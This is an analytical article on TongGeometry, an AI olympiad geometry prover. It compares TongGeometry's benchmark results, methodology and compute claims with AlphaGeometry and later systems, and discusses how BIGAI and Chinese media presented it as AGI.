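Zhang and colleagues compared TongGeometry with AlphaGeometry on IMO-AG-30, the thirty IMO problems that AlphaGeometry's developers compiled, and on MO-TG-225, a larger set that Zhang's team compiled. Each program had 90 minutes per problem.

| Problems solved | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | – |
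| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | – |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | – |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| Average contestant | 15.2 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine (DD+AR) alone | 14 | 74 |

The second set has no human averages because its problems come from so many different contests.

### The thirty IMO problems

Trinh and colleagues chose thirty of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 onwards. They left out the combinatorial ones and kept the 75% of the remainder that they could write in AlphaGeometry's input language. This selection makes the set easier for AlphaGeometry than IMO geometry as a whole. AlphaGeometry solved 83% of the set, but only 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

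The set also splits some contest problems into parts. For example, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) list "2008 P1B", one part of the first problem of the 2008 contest, as a separate entry in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*.

As with the 2024 problem, translating a problem for a program can supply part of the solution. Problem 6 of the 2008 contest starts with a quadrilateral ABCD and a circle ω that touches the extensions of its sides. Most quadrilaterals have no such circle, so a program can't draw ABCD and then add ω. The version that Duan and colleagues print, which follows AlphaGeometry's, instead starts with ω, marks four points on it, draws the tangents there, and obtains A, B, C and D as the points where the tangents cross. The figure therefore contains the four points of contact before the program's solving time begins. This help is modest here, because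 a good contestant would soon mark those points anyway.

The human averages come from contest scores. Trinh and colleagues divided each score by seven, the maximum for a problem, so four points count as 0.57 of a problem. The gold medallists' 25.9 is the total over the thirty problems, an average of about six points out of seven on each. It combines medallists from many years, since nobody sat all thirty problems.

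A program, by contrast, scores one for a proof and zero for anything else. A contestant who solved all thirty problems but lost one of the seven points on each for a gap in the argument would score 25.7, slightly below the gold medallists' average of 25.9. Part of the difference between 25.9 and 30 may therefore come from how judges mark written work. Contestants also start from a problem in words and share each day's time among three problems, most of which are usually not geometry. Trinh and colleagues themselves call the comparison approximate.

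Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that TongGeometry outperformed gold medallists "for the first time". In the abstract of the journal version, they limited the claim to "this specific dataset".

Even on this dataset, TongGeometry was only the first single system to pass 25.9. Sinha and colleagues had passed it in April 2024, eight months before the preprint, by combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's algebraic method. They reran Wu's method in the program Java Geometry Expert and solved 15 of the thirty problems instead of ten, although they couldn't translate four of the problems. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Two of the 15 were problems AlphaGeometry had missed, which brought the combined total to 27. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this result and still give Wu's method a score of ten.

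### How much the thirty can show

Duan and colleagues also solved 25 of the thirty problems, without learned judgement, by adding auxiliary points at random and running a fast AlphaGeometry-type engine after each attempt. They consider most of the problems relatively easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on their scale from 1 to 7.

The five problems that AlphaGeometry missed are more informative. Sicca and colleagues list them as 2008 P1B, 2006 P6, 2011 P6, 2019 P2 and 2021 P3. (The second is presumably a slip for 2008 P6, since the 2006 problem is an inequality about areas, which AlphaGeometry's language can't express.) Wu's method proves 2008 P1B and 2021 P3, and Sicca and colleagues' rebuilt engine also proves 2008 P1B. TongGeometry solved all five, including the three that none of the other methods proved.

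TongGeometry's lead still rests on a small sample of five problems. If the two programs were equally good, and each of the five problems on which they differ was equally likely to be solved by either program, TongGeometry would solve all five once in 32 times. That is decent evidence that TongGeometry is stronger on problems like these, but little evidence of how much stronger.

The lead may be six, because Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 1 from 2020 is wrong. Its ninth step assumes without justification that the points M, N and E lie on a line. They could check this because Trinh and colleagues had published all of AlphaGeometry's proofs. The TongGeometry preprint contains only two proofs of one IMO problem, from 2024, which is not among the thirty. As far as the preprint shows, the gold medallist who approved those two proofs was not asked about the thirty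 problems. TongGeometry's engine works by fixed rules, so most of its proofs are probably sound, but AlphaGeometry's engine also works by fixed rules and one of its proofs was wrong.

### What the language models add to each engine

Subtracting each engine's score from the full system's gives the number of problems that needed the language models:

| | Engine alone | Added by the models | Unsolved |
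|---|---|---|---|
| TongGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| TongGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 101 | 82 | 42 |
| AlphaGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 74 | 28 | 123 |

On the IMO problems, TongGeometry's models add 12 solutions to what its engine solves alone, and AlphaGeometry's models add 11. TongGeometry's better engine accounts for the other four problems in its five-problem lead. Its models solved every problem the engine left, so this set can't measure how much better than AlphaGeometry's they might be.

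On the larger benchmark, TongGeometry solved 81 more problems than AlphaGeometry. Its engine accounts for 27 of that difference and its models for 54. TongGeometry's models solved 66% of the problems its engine had left unsolved, while AlphaGeometry's solved 19% of those left by its own engine. TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101 problems, nearly as many as the full AlphaGeometry system.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that TongGeometry uses its neural models more effectively, but they compare the engine's share of the problems each system solved, which is 72.5% for AlphaGeometry and 55.2% for TongGeometry. This measure is a little awkward because a worse engine also lowers the engine's share. The share of leftover problems solved avoids this, and TongGeometry still does better on it. That figure probably understates TongGeometry's advantage, since a stronger engine leaves harder problems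 behind.

Of the problems its engine left unsolved, AlphaGeometry's models solved 11 of 16 (69%) on the IMO set but only 28 of 151 (19%) on the new benchmark.

One plausible cause of AlphaGeometry's low score on MO-TG-225 is that the problems are harder. Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on 409 olympiad problems with human difficulty ratings, and it solved 177 of them, or 43.3%, close to its 45.3% on MO-TG-225. It solved 73% of the problems rated below 3, 39% of those between 3 and 4, 18% of those between 4 and 5, and none of the 22 hardest. The average rating was 3.47, so a set moderately harder than the IMO problems is enough to bring AlphaGeometry's score below half. Zhang and colleagues don't give difficulty ratings for their 225 problems, and Duan and colleagues used a much smaller search than the original, so the similar scores could be partly luck. Still, a group with no stake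 in TongGeometry also got a low score for AlphaGeometry on a large new set.

### A test set built by the winning side

According to the preprint, Zhang and colleagues selected the 225 problems "from our pool of 196 examples used to calculate search statistics". A pool of 196 can't contain 225 different problems, and the preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that some contest problems were split into more than one formal problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that 45 IMO problems became 50 this way, a ratio of 1.11. The ratio of 225 to 196 is 1.15. If so, the set contains somewhat less independent evidence than its size suggests, because a program that proves one half of a problem will often prove the other. Splitting problems couldn't produce a lead of 81, and a misprint in either number would matter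 even less.

Using the same pool to guide the data search is a more serious concern. TongGeometry's models were trained on figures that resemble these olympiad problems, whereas AlphaGeometry's were trained on random figures. Zhang and colleagues state that none of the 225 problems is in the training data, but the people who built that data knew what kinds of figures the test would contain.

This could have raised the number of problems that the models added, which was 82. The effect is hard to quantify because nobody has tested TongGeometry on a large set of olympiad problems from outside the pool. IMO-AG-30 is only a partial substitute, since the pool of past olympiad problems may include some of its 30 problems. The guidance could hardly have changed AlphaGeometry's result of 102. It had no direct effect on either engine, because an engine doesn't train on data.

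The developers could also have adjusted their engine's rules while working on the MO-TG-225 problems. If they had tuned the rules closely to that benchmark, the engine should have a bigger lead there than on IMO-AG-30, but the lead is 12 percentage points on MO-TG-225 and 13 on IMO-AG-30.

Answers could also have leaked through DeepSeek-Coder, the apparent starting point for TongGeometry's models. It had already trained on a large body of public code and text, which may include discussions of old olympiad problems, whereas AlphaGeometry's model was trained from scratch. The advantage is probably small, because a forum post in English is very different from a command in TongGeometry's own language. TongGeometry also solved the 2024 IMO problem, which had few documented solutions when its models were trained. This suggests that it doesn't depend on having read the answer.

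Choosing the problems gave TongGeometry's developers another advantage. They could only use problems that their language could express, and they may have preferred the kinds of figures they already had in mind. AlphaGeometry's developers had the same advantage with IMO-AG-30, but only TongGeometry won on the other system's benchmark.

### Translating for both programs

The two programs use different input languages, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the IMO problems for TongGeometry and the 225 problems for AlphaGeometry. Extra points can make one version of a problem easier to prove than the other. To allow for this in their own comparison, Duan and colleagues added a circle's centre to their version when AlphaGeometry's language had to introduce it, even though their language could leave it out.

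Mistakes are easy to make when converting contest problems. Duan and colleagues first tried GPT-4o, but less than 20% of the problems it converted passed a numerical check. They revised the rest by hand where they could. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a more recent system that translates geometry problems into the proof language Lean and proves them there. Experts had to repair the formal statements of 14 out of 43 past IMO problems before the system could prove what the contest had asked.

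Zhang and colleagues don't report how they checked their translations, or how they counted problems that AlphaGeometry's language can't express. The worst case would be that a quarter of the 225 problems couldn't be expressed, as with IMO geometry, and that all of those counted as failures. AlphaGeometry would then have solved 102 of the remaining 169, or 60%, which is much better than 45% but still well below TongGeometry's 81% on the full set.

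A smaller search could also have lowered AlphaGeometry's score. The preprint doesn't give the hardware for AlphaGeometry's run on MO-TG-225. Trinh and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry solves 25 of the IMO problems when it keeps 512 partial solutions at a time, but 21 when it keeps only 8. The engine alone solves 14, so the smaller search reduces the number of problems the model adds from 11 to seven. If Zhang and colleagues used such a reduced search and the same proportion held, the full search would have added 44 problems to the engine's 74, for a total of 118.

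Neither correction closes the gap, and even together they would probably leave TongGeometry ahead. The exact margin of 81 problems is much less certain.

### The 38 minutes

TongGeometry's slowest solution to any of the thirty IMO problems took less than 38 minutes. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900KF processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

They describe the processor as having 32 cores. Intel's *13th gen core desktop brief* gives 24 for Core i9 processors of that generation, eight fast and sixteen slower but more efficient. The chip can run 32 threads, or streams of instructions, at once because each fast core handles two. The error overstates the machine's power, so correcting it makes TongGeometry's result slightly more impressive.

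The preprint contrasts this with the 246 processor cores and four Nvidia V100 cards that AlphaGeometry needed to finish in under 90 minutes. The *South China Morning Post* article on Peking University's site treats the two times as a direct speed comparison, with TongGeometry "taking less than half the time".

That doesn't follow, because 90 minutes is a limit, and a program that finishes every problem in 20 minutes also meets it. Comparing speeds would require AlphaGeometry's actual times on the same problems, preferably on the same machine.

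AlphaGeometry scored 25 using a shared pool of 10,000 processors, a setup that its hardware figures don't describe either. Trinh and colleagues timed the engine and the language model, and used those times to calculate how much hardware each problem would need on its own to finish within various time limits. The 246 cores apparently come from this calculation.

Comparing the systems by number of graphics cards is also misleading. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017 and the RTX 4090 in 2022, so one RTX 4090 can replace several V100s for some kinds of work.

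TongGeometry seems to need far less computing power per problem than AlphaGeometry. It used at most 32 threads for 38 minutes, or about 20 thread-hours. AlphaGeometry was allowed 246 cores for 90 minutes, or 369 core-hours, about 18 times as much. The true ratio could be quite different, because a thread is not a full core and the AlphaGeometry figure is a limit rather than measured use, but only large errors would reverse the comparison.

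Some of this difference comes from programming. On the same machine, Duan and colleagues' engine averaged 1.75 seconds per IMO problem, against 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. A faster engine lets a program try more constructions in the same time, even if its suggestions are no better. TongGeometry's lower hardware needs are therefore not, on their own, evidence of better-trained models.

Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGeometry's setup "inaccessible to most users". This is true of the full search, but AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems when it kept 8 partial solutions at a time, using less than 2% of the original search budget. Duan and colleagues ran it on one machine with 64 cores and a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. People without a cluster can use AlphaGeometry if they accept a lower score.

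These figures exclude the computation used to build the systems. TongGeometry's data search took about as much processor time as 370,000 of its slowest IMO solutions, and the preprint doesn't report how much computation was used to train the models. A user with a finished copy of the program wouldn't have to repeat any of this work.

### Code, data and independent checks

A finished copy of TongGeometry is hard to get. The preprint has no statement on the availability of code or data, and the journal article's entries on the websites of BIGAI and Yixin Zhu, a corresponding author, link to neither. If there is a public release, the article's own availability statement should mention it.

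There also appears to be no independent replication of TongGeometry's scores. The AlphaGeometry2 paper lists TongGeometry's 18, 28 and 30 on IMO-AG-30, but these numbers come from the TongGeometry preprint. The paper gives no TongGeometry score on IMO-AG-50, its larger set covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. Repeating the same measurement in new papers can make a result look better confirmed than it is.

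ByteDance's Seed-Geometry comes closest to a replication. Its strong results with the same basic design are good evidence that the approach works, but they don't confirm TongGeometry's scores of 30 and 183, because the engine, training data and model are all different. It is also unclear whether the team is independent, because *Seed-Prover* lists a contributor named Chi Zhang, which is also the name of TongGeometry's first author, although the name is common.

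Outside researchers have scrutinised AlphaGeometry much more than TongGeometry. Trinh and colleagues released the code for AlphaGeometry's engine and the full system under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Sinha and colleagues used the code to reproduce the engine's score, Sicca and colleagues rebuilt the engine and found conditions hidden in its rules, and Duan and colleagues ran the whole system on new problems.

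If the developers published TongGeometry's thirty proofs, other people could check its perfect score without a full release by reading them line by line, as Duan and colleagues did with AlphaGeometry's. Confirming that TongGeometry solved 183 of the 225 problems would also require the problem statements in both languages, and measuring the effect of the 196-problem pool would require the program.

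## Comparison with other geometry systems and general language models

Between 2024 and 2026, several programs outscored the average gold medallist on past IMO geometry problems, and more than one team claimed to be first. Zhang and colleagues made that claim in December 2024, when TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, a set on which gold medallists average 25.9.

### Who passed the gold medallists first

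Sinha and colleagues had made the same claim eight months earlier. They ran AlphaGeometry and Wu's method in parallel, stopping as soon as either proved the theorem, and solved 27 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry alone.

Combining AlphaGeometry with Wu's method is a fair way to build a prover, since anyone can run two programs on the same problem. The proofs of the two extra problems are less satisfying to read, because they consist of algebra. The total of 27 may also be one too high, since Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. If Wu's method doesn't prove that problem either, the combination solves 26, which is still 0.1 more than the gold medallists' average.

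Sinha and colleagues also tried Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine but without its language model. On a laptop, with five minutes per problem, the combination solved 21, about two fewer than the average silver medallist. Wu's method usually either finished almost at once or ran out of memory.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind made the third claim to be first to reach gold-medallist performance, for AlphaGeometry2. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* dismisses the earlier result by Sinha and colleagues in a footnote because they used only a subset of IMO problems. The same objection applies to TongGeometry, whose result comes from the same thirty problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, on which gold medallists averaged 40.9.

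By publication date, the combination with Wu's method was the first to pass the gold medallists on the thirty problems, TongGeometry was the first single program to do so, and AlphaGeometry2 was the first to pass them on the full set. However, a version of AlphaGeometry2 took part in Google DeepMind's attempt at the 2024 IMO, five months before the TongGeometry preprint. It solved Problem 4 within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solution full marks. The AlphaGeometry2 paper doesn't give that version's score on older problems, so it may have passed the gold medallists before TongGeometry did.

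### AlphaGeometry2

The first AlphaGeometry's input language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2's can express 88%. AlphaGeometry2's language can express questions about the size of an angle, statements that one length is the sum of two others, and problems in which one point moves along a line while another traces a circle. It still can't express inequalities, solid geometry, or problems about an unspecified number of points.

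The older language also defined each point as the intersection of at most two lines or circles. That rules out a problem that starts with a triangle whose incentre I is twice as far from A as from B. Two angle bisectors already fix I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle itself, and a program can't draw the figure one point at a time. AlphaGeometry2 starts with a rough drawing and adjusts all the coordinates together until every condition holds. This method produced drawings for 43 of 44 IMO problems within an hour.

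The new engine can also work with two names for the same point, which helps with a common kind of proof. For example, to prove that the intersection X of lines *a* and *b* lies on a circle, it may be easier to take a point X′ where *a* meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on *b*. Both points then lie on *a* and *b*, so they are the same point, and X lies on the circle. The first AlphaGeometry couldn't make this argument because it treated all points as different.

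Google DeepMind also made the engine much faster. To find similar triangles, the new version goes through all triples of points, records the shape of each triangle and looks for repeats. The old search could take time proportional to the eighth power of the number of points. The new search and a rewrite of the core calculations in C++ cut the average time on 25 hard IMO problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

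AlphaGeometry2 runs several search trees at once. Some are wide and shallow, others are narrow and deep, and they use different language models. If one tree adds a point and then proves, for example, that two lines of the original figure are parallel, the program stores this fact in a shared database. The lines were parallel before the point was added, so every other tree can use the fact without adding the point, even if the first tree fails to solve the problem.

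A version of AlphaGeometry2 that kept the first AlphaGeometry's setup solved 38 of the 50 problems, and the full system solved 42, or 84%. On the smaller benchmark, the two versions solved 28 and 30. TongGeometry also solved 28 without its value model and 30 with it, so both teams needed more than a basic search to solve the last two problems.

Both programs still depend on someone translating the problem into a formal language. *NL2AGBench* (2026), which tests how well language models do this for AlphaGeometry, calls translation a key bottleneck and mentions TongGeometry among the systems that need it. The AlphaGeometry2 team made some progress by asking Gemini, Google's general model, to translate each problem five times and combine the results into one translation. This worked for 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language can express.

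AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry have the same score on the thirty problems, and nobody has published a direct test of one against the other. Zhu and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has not released AlphaGeometry2's trained models, so outsiders can't easily run such a test.

### Later provers

ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, the successor to TongGeometry, solved 43 of the 50 problems. According to *Seed-Prover*, AlphaGeometry2 solved some problems that Seed-Geometry did not, and these required a calculation instead of a proof, so AlphaGeometry2's algebra may have helped.

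ByteDance also tested Seed-Geometry on 39 hard problems from IMO shortlists and reports that it solved 22, against 19 for AlphaGeometry2. However, Google DeepMind reported no result for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those ten. On the 29 problems with results for both programs, Seed-Geometry therefore solved at most 19, no more than AlphaGeometry2.

Duan and colleagues' program, HAGeo, has no neural networks, so it helps show how much they contribute. In each attempt it adds up to six points, many of them chosen because they lie on an existing line or circle in the drawing, and runs its engine. With 4,096 attempts per problem on a 64-core machine without a graphics card, it solved 28 of the thirty IMO problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. A good choice of simple points was therefore enough to beat the gold medallists on these problems and match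 TongGeometry with only its policy model. On Duan and colleagues' own set of 409 rated problems, HAGeo solved 70% with twice as many attempts, but only two of the 22 hardest.

GenesisGeo, from Zhejiang University and partners, gives its language model a picture of the figure along with the text. Zhu and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could find auxiliary constructions by looking, as people often do. Their model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on a million generated problems with diagrams. It solved 29 of the 30 IMO problems, while a version trained only on text solved 28. On the 409-problem set, from which they dropped five problems, adding pictures raised the total from 270 to 278, also a small gain. Google DeepMind found that pictures didn't improve a single model, but a model trained with them did help as one member of its group of search trees.

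Zhao and colleagues built InternGeometry on a general language model with 32 billion parameters. The system sends both claims and constructions to its engine. It solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, compared with about 300 million for AlphaGeometry2.

Of these examples, 7,000 came from existing problems and taught the model to use the engine. The other 6,000 were new problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A step earned a reward only if it succeeded and the attempt ended in a complete proof. If the step added a point, that point also had to appear in the proof.

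The program adjusted the problems' difficulty as the model improved. If a fraction *p* of the model's attempts succeed, and each attempt scores 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, the average distance between an attempt's score and the mean is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This distance is 0.18 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and peaks at 0.5 when it succeeds half the time, so problems at that level give the clearest contrast between good and bad attempts.

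The model solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems after training with the adjustable schedule, and 38 after training on the same mixture of problems in random order. It solved 29 after training only on easy problems, 24 after training only on hard ones, and 22 before reinforcement learning.

The comparison of 13,000 examples with 300 million is partly misleading because InternGeometry's base model had already learned a lot of mathematics. InternGeometry also had up to 256 attempts at each problem. Part of its advantage over AlphaGeometry2 may come from its engine. Zhao and colleagues added standard tools to it, such as Menelaus' theorem, which tests whether points on the sides of a triangle lie on one line. InternGeometry solved two problems, from 2018 and 2023, that AlphaGeometry2 had failed to solve. The AlphaGeometry2 team had blamed those failures on a lack of similar tools.

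### Thirty problems and fifty problems

| System | First public | Of 30 | Of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | April 2024 | 27 | – |
| TongGeometry | December 2024 | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | February 2025 | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | July 2025 | 30 | 43 |
| GenesisGeo | September 2025, later revised | 29 | – |
| HAGeo | December 2025 | 28 | – |
| InternGeometry | December 2025 | 30 | 44 |
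| Average gold medallist | | 25.9 | 40.9 |

TongGeometry solved all of the thirty problems and InternGeometry solved 88% of the fifty, but these scores don't show that TongGeometry is better, because the sets differ in difficulty. The thirty are all problems that the first AlphaGeometry's language can express, and the fifty add twenty that Trinh and colleagues left out or that appeared later. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the thirty but only two of the added twenty. The added problems are also somewhat harder for people. Gold medallists averaged 86% on the thirty, and their averages on the two sets imply 15 out of 20, or 75%, on the others.

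In Zhao and colleagues' problem-by-problem results, AlphaGeometry2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry failed only on problems among the twenty added to the original thirty. All three match TongGeometry's perfect score on those thirty, so the smaller benchmark can no longer separate the leading systems.

TongGeometry is known to have solved only one of the twenty, the 2024 problem, which gives it at least 31 out of 50. It would have to solve ten of the other nineteen to beat the gold medallists' 40.9. This is plausible, because Seed-Geometry, which has a similar design, solved twelve of those nineteen, but nobody has published such a test of TongGeometry.

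Scores on the larger set also have little room to rise. AlphaGeometry2's language can express 44 of the fifty problems, and InternGeometry solved exactly those. None of the three systems solved five of the remaining six. The differences between scores of 42, 43 and 44 therefore depend partly on which problems each program can express, and further gains would have to come from inequalities and other problems that these engines weren't built for.

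A program's score can also depend on how it is tested. Duan and colleagues report that the first AlphaGeometry solved 177 problems in the 409-problem set. Zhu and colleagues, who dropped five of those problems, report 112. The dropped problems can account for at most five of the 65-problem gap. Zhu and colleagues also kept more partial solutions, but searched fewer levels deep and allowed less time. A difference of one or two problems between systems tested by different teams therefore means very little.

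TongGeometry does lead when the engines are compared on their own. Its engine solves 18 of the thirty problems, while AlphaGeometry2's and HAGeo's each solve 15. GenesisGeo's solves 16, as does the engine in *Euclid-Omni*, a 2026 system that handles both proofs and calculations. These other engines all include algebra, and TongGeometry's does not. The translations of the problems may differ in how many points they supply, but the result is still good evidence that Zhang and colleagues built an unusually strong set of rules.

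### General language models

In late 2024, general language models performed far worse than these programs. Zhang and colleagues gave the thirty IMO problems in their original wording to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and neither solved any. Their proofs contained faulty logic and invented intermediate results. On MO-TG-225, TongGeometry's own benchmark of 225 problems, GPT-4o solved two and o1-preview solved six. These totals are generous, because Zhang and colleagues accepted answers that assumed a well-known theorem when asked to prove it. The AlphaGeometry2 team also recorded scores of zero for OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini.

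General language models added little to a geometry engine. In *Euclid-Omni*'s tests, the engine solved 16 of the thirty problems on its own and 17 when either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested constructions. With a smaller model trained on 100,000 generated geometry problems, the same engine solved 22, so specialized training helped more than broad mathematical knowledge in choosing auxiliary points.

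At the IMO in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *Aristotle* reports that the models wrote their solutions in natural language and that human judges marked them.

ByteDance also took part in 2025, with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. Lean had too little support for geometry, so the team gave Problem 2 to Seed-Geometry, which solved it in two seconds after people had translated it. The Lean prover took days on some of the other problems. HAGeo and InternGeometry later solved Problem 2 as well, HAGeo within 20 seconds.

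A year later, general models had reached full marks. The news article *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, an Agence France-Presse story in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, reports that models from two Chinese companies earned perfect scores on the questions given to human contestants.

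A score of 42 requires a complete proof for every problem on the paper, whatever the subject. TongGeometry can attempt only the geometry problems, and only after someone has rewritten them as lists of constructions. General models are not limited to a special input language, so they can also attempt the inequality problems that none of the specialised programs could solve.

The IMO has averaged fewer than two geometry problems a year since 2000, so a perfect score on one contest is a small sample and can't be converted into a score out of fifty. But it would be hard to argue that general models still need a specialised program for contest geometry. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026), an essay by a New York high school student, suggests that the best AI is now probably better than any individual at olympiad problems. Bradford had spent about forty minutes solving a problem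 of their own, and GPT-6 found a much cleaner solution in about three.

### What a specialised prover still offers

The clearest remaining advantage of geometry systems is low cost. TongGeometry needed at most 38 minutes per problem on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and HAGeo needs no graphics card. A school or contest organiser could run such a program all day on its own machine without paying for each problem. This advantage may not last, because RedNote has promised to release dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family, for anyone to download. Low cost also does little for TongGeometry's reputation if people can't get a copy. GenesisGeo's developers, by contrast, have released their million training problems.

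Specialised provers also produce proofs that are easier to check. Each line of TongGeometry's output cites the facts it relies on, so a reader can check one step at a time. A proof in ordinary prose may contain a gap that only an expert would notice. ByteDance's team says such proofs are extremely difficult to check, even for people, which was one of its reasons for using Lean.

An experiment in *Euclid-Omni* shows how much an engine can help with routine checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered only 69.6% of 1,000 generated calculation problems when it worked from the text and diagram. When an engine supplied the solutions and Gemini only put them into words, every answer was correct. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but someone building a large collection of exercises would still have to find them.

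AlphaGeometry's faulty proof of a 2020 IMO problem shows that an engine's output can contain mistakes. Once general models can routinely write geometry proofs in Lean, a custom engine will have little advantage in reliability, although it may still be faster and produce proofs that are easier to read.

TongGeometry's approach has held up best in problem generation. In Bradford's experience, AI's skill at solving olympiad problems doesn't carry over well to writing good ones. This is one student's opinion, and TongGeometry also needed human experts to find ten problems worth submitting, but those experts could start from a large supply of theorems that already had proofs.

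Generated problems can also help train general models. InternGeometry learned from problems that a program had built to a chosen difficulty. An engine automatically checked each attempt, so no human had to write solutions or mark answers for that stage of training. A generator like TongGeometry's could supply such problems in very large numbers, even if nobody used TongGeometry's language models to solve them.

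## How BIGAI and Chinese media presented the result

When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published TongGeometry in January 2026, AlphaGeometry2 had been public for almost a year and general language models had reached gold-medal level at an IMO. The main Chinese news reports that week mentioned neither. Yang wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that the Chinese team had comprehensively surpassed the top international level, as represented by DeepMind. On 27 January, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) called TongGeometry a "general artificial intelligence (AGI) system" in an English report that China Daily also carried.

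The two reports probably draw on the same press release. Both describe TongGeometry as a star pupil who is also a master teacher, and both quote the same two team members, often in the same words.

### BIGAI and the Tong series

BIGAI is a non-profit research institute supported by the Beijing city government and China's science ministry, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a corresponding author of the TongGeometry paper. He received his doctorate from Harvard in 1996, worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020 to set up the institute.

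Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means software that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks. *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI lab to openly make AGI its sole mission. Zhu has told state bodies that the project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

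*Tong* (通) is the first character of the Chinese word for "general", and BIGAI puts it in the names of most of its products, including an operating system (TongOS), a programming language (TongPL) and a simulator for training agents (TongSim). The best known is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl in a virtual world. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) put her at the level of a three- to four-year-old child, based on BIGAI's own test. *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (He, 2026) put version 3.0, which BIGAI released in March 2026, at the level of a five- or six-year-old. TongGeometry's Chinese name, 通矩, combines *tong* with the character for a carpenter's square.

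BIGAI's slogan for its research is "small data, big tasks", an idea older than the institute. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) criticised the usual practice of training a system on huge amounts of data for one narrow task, which they called "big data for small tasks". They wanted a single system with enough common sense to handle many tasks after seeing little data. For example, a person who sees a ketchup bottle standing on its cap understands, without needing thousands of labelled pictures, that somebody wants gravity to bring the sauce down. Two of TongGeometry's corresponding authors, Song-Chun Zhu and Yixin Zhu, worked on the 2020 paper.

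The slogan also fits a political argument that Yuan (2025) reported in *Song-Chun Zhu* a year before the TongGeometry reports. Zhu argued that a US-dominated narrative treats data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. He thinks this damages confidence elsewhere and sends investment to the United States, and he wants China to build its own narrative. A Chinese program that beats DeepMind's on one consumer graphics card suits that argument. This may help explain why both reports emphasize the card, but it doesn't show that Zhu shaped the coverage.

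### The AGI label

The institute's name contains the Chinese term 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". People disagree about whether it means the same as AGI. The translator of Yuan's interview chose "general purpose artificial intelligence", reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. The Beijing government's English page on Tong Tong also uses "general-purpose".

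William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese AI at the same Georgetown centre, disagree. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that their team had read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. They said Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Ben Goertzel was popularising as AGI. Goertzel came to prefer Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". Xinhua's phrase, "general artificial intelligence (AGI)", combines the Chinese word order with the English abbreviation.

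BIGAI uses the term to mean AGI, though other Chinese writers may not. Its English website introduces a team "in pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence", and its logo forms the character 通 from the letters A, G and I. Yang also writes "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term, a few paragraphs after applying that term to TongGeometry. So Xinhua's translation was reasonable, and the error was already in the Chinese text. The softer translation would also have been wrong, because a program that handles only plane geometry isn't general-purpose.

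TongGeometry also fails Song-Chun Zhu's own definition of general AI. He told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks instead of a predefined set, find tasks for itself in the situations it meets, and act on its own values instead of being driven passively by data. TongGeometry can prove theorems about points, lines and circles, and compose new ones. It comes closest to the second requirement, because its generator finds theorems without a person specifying them, but it finds only theorems. It has a "value model", but this estimates how many constructions a proof still needs, whereas Zhu means values that give an agent its motives.

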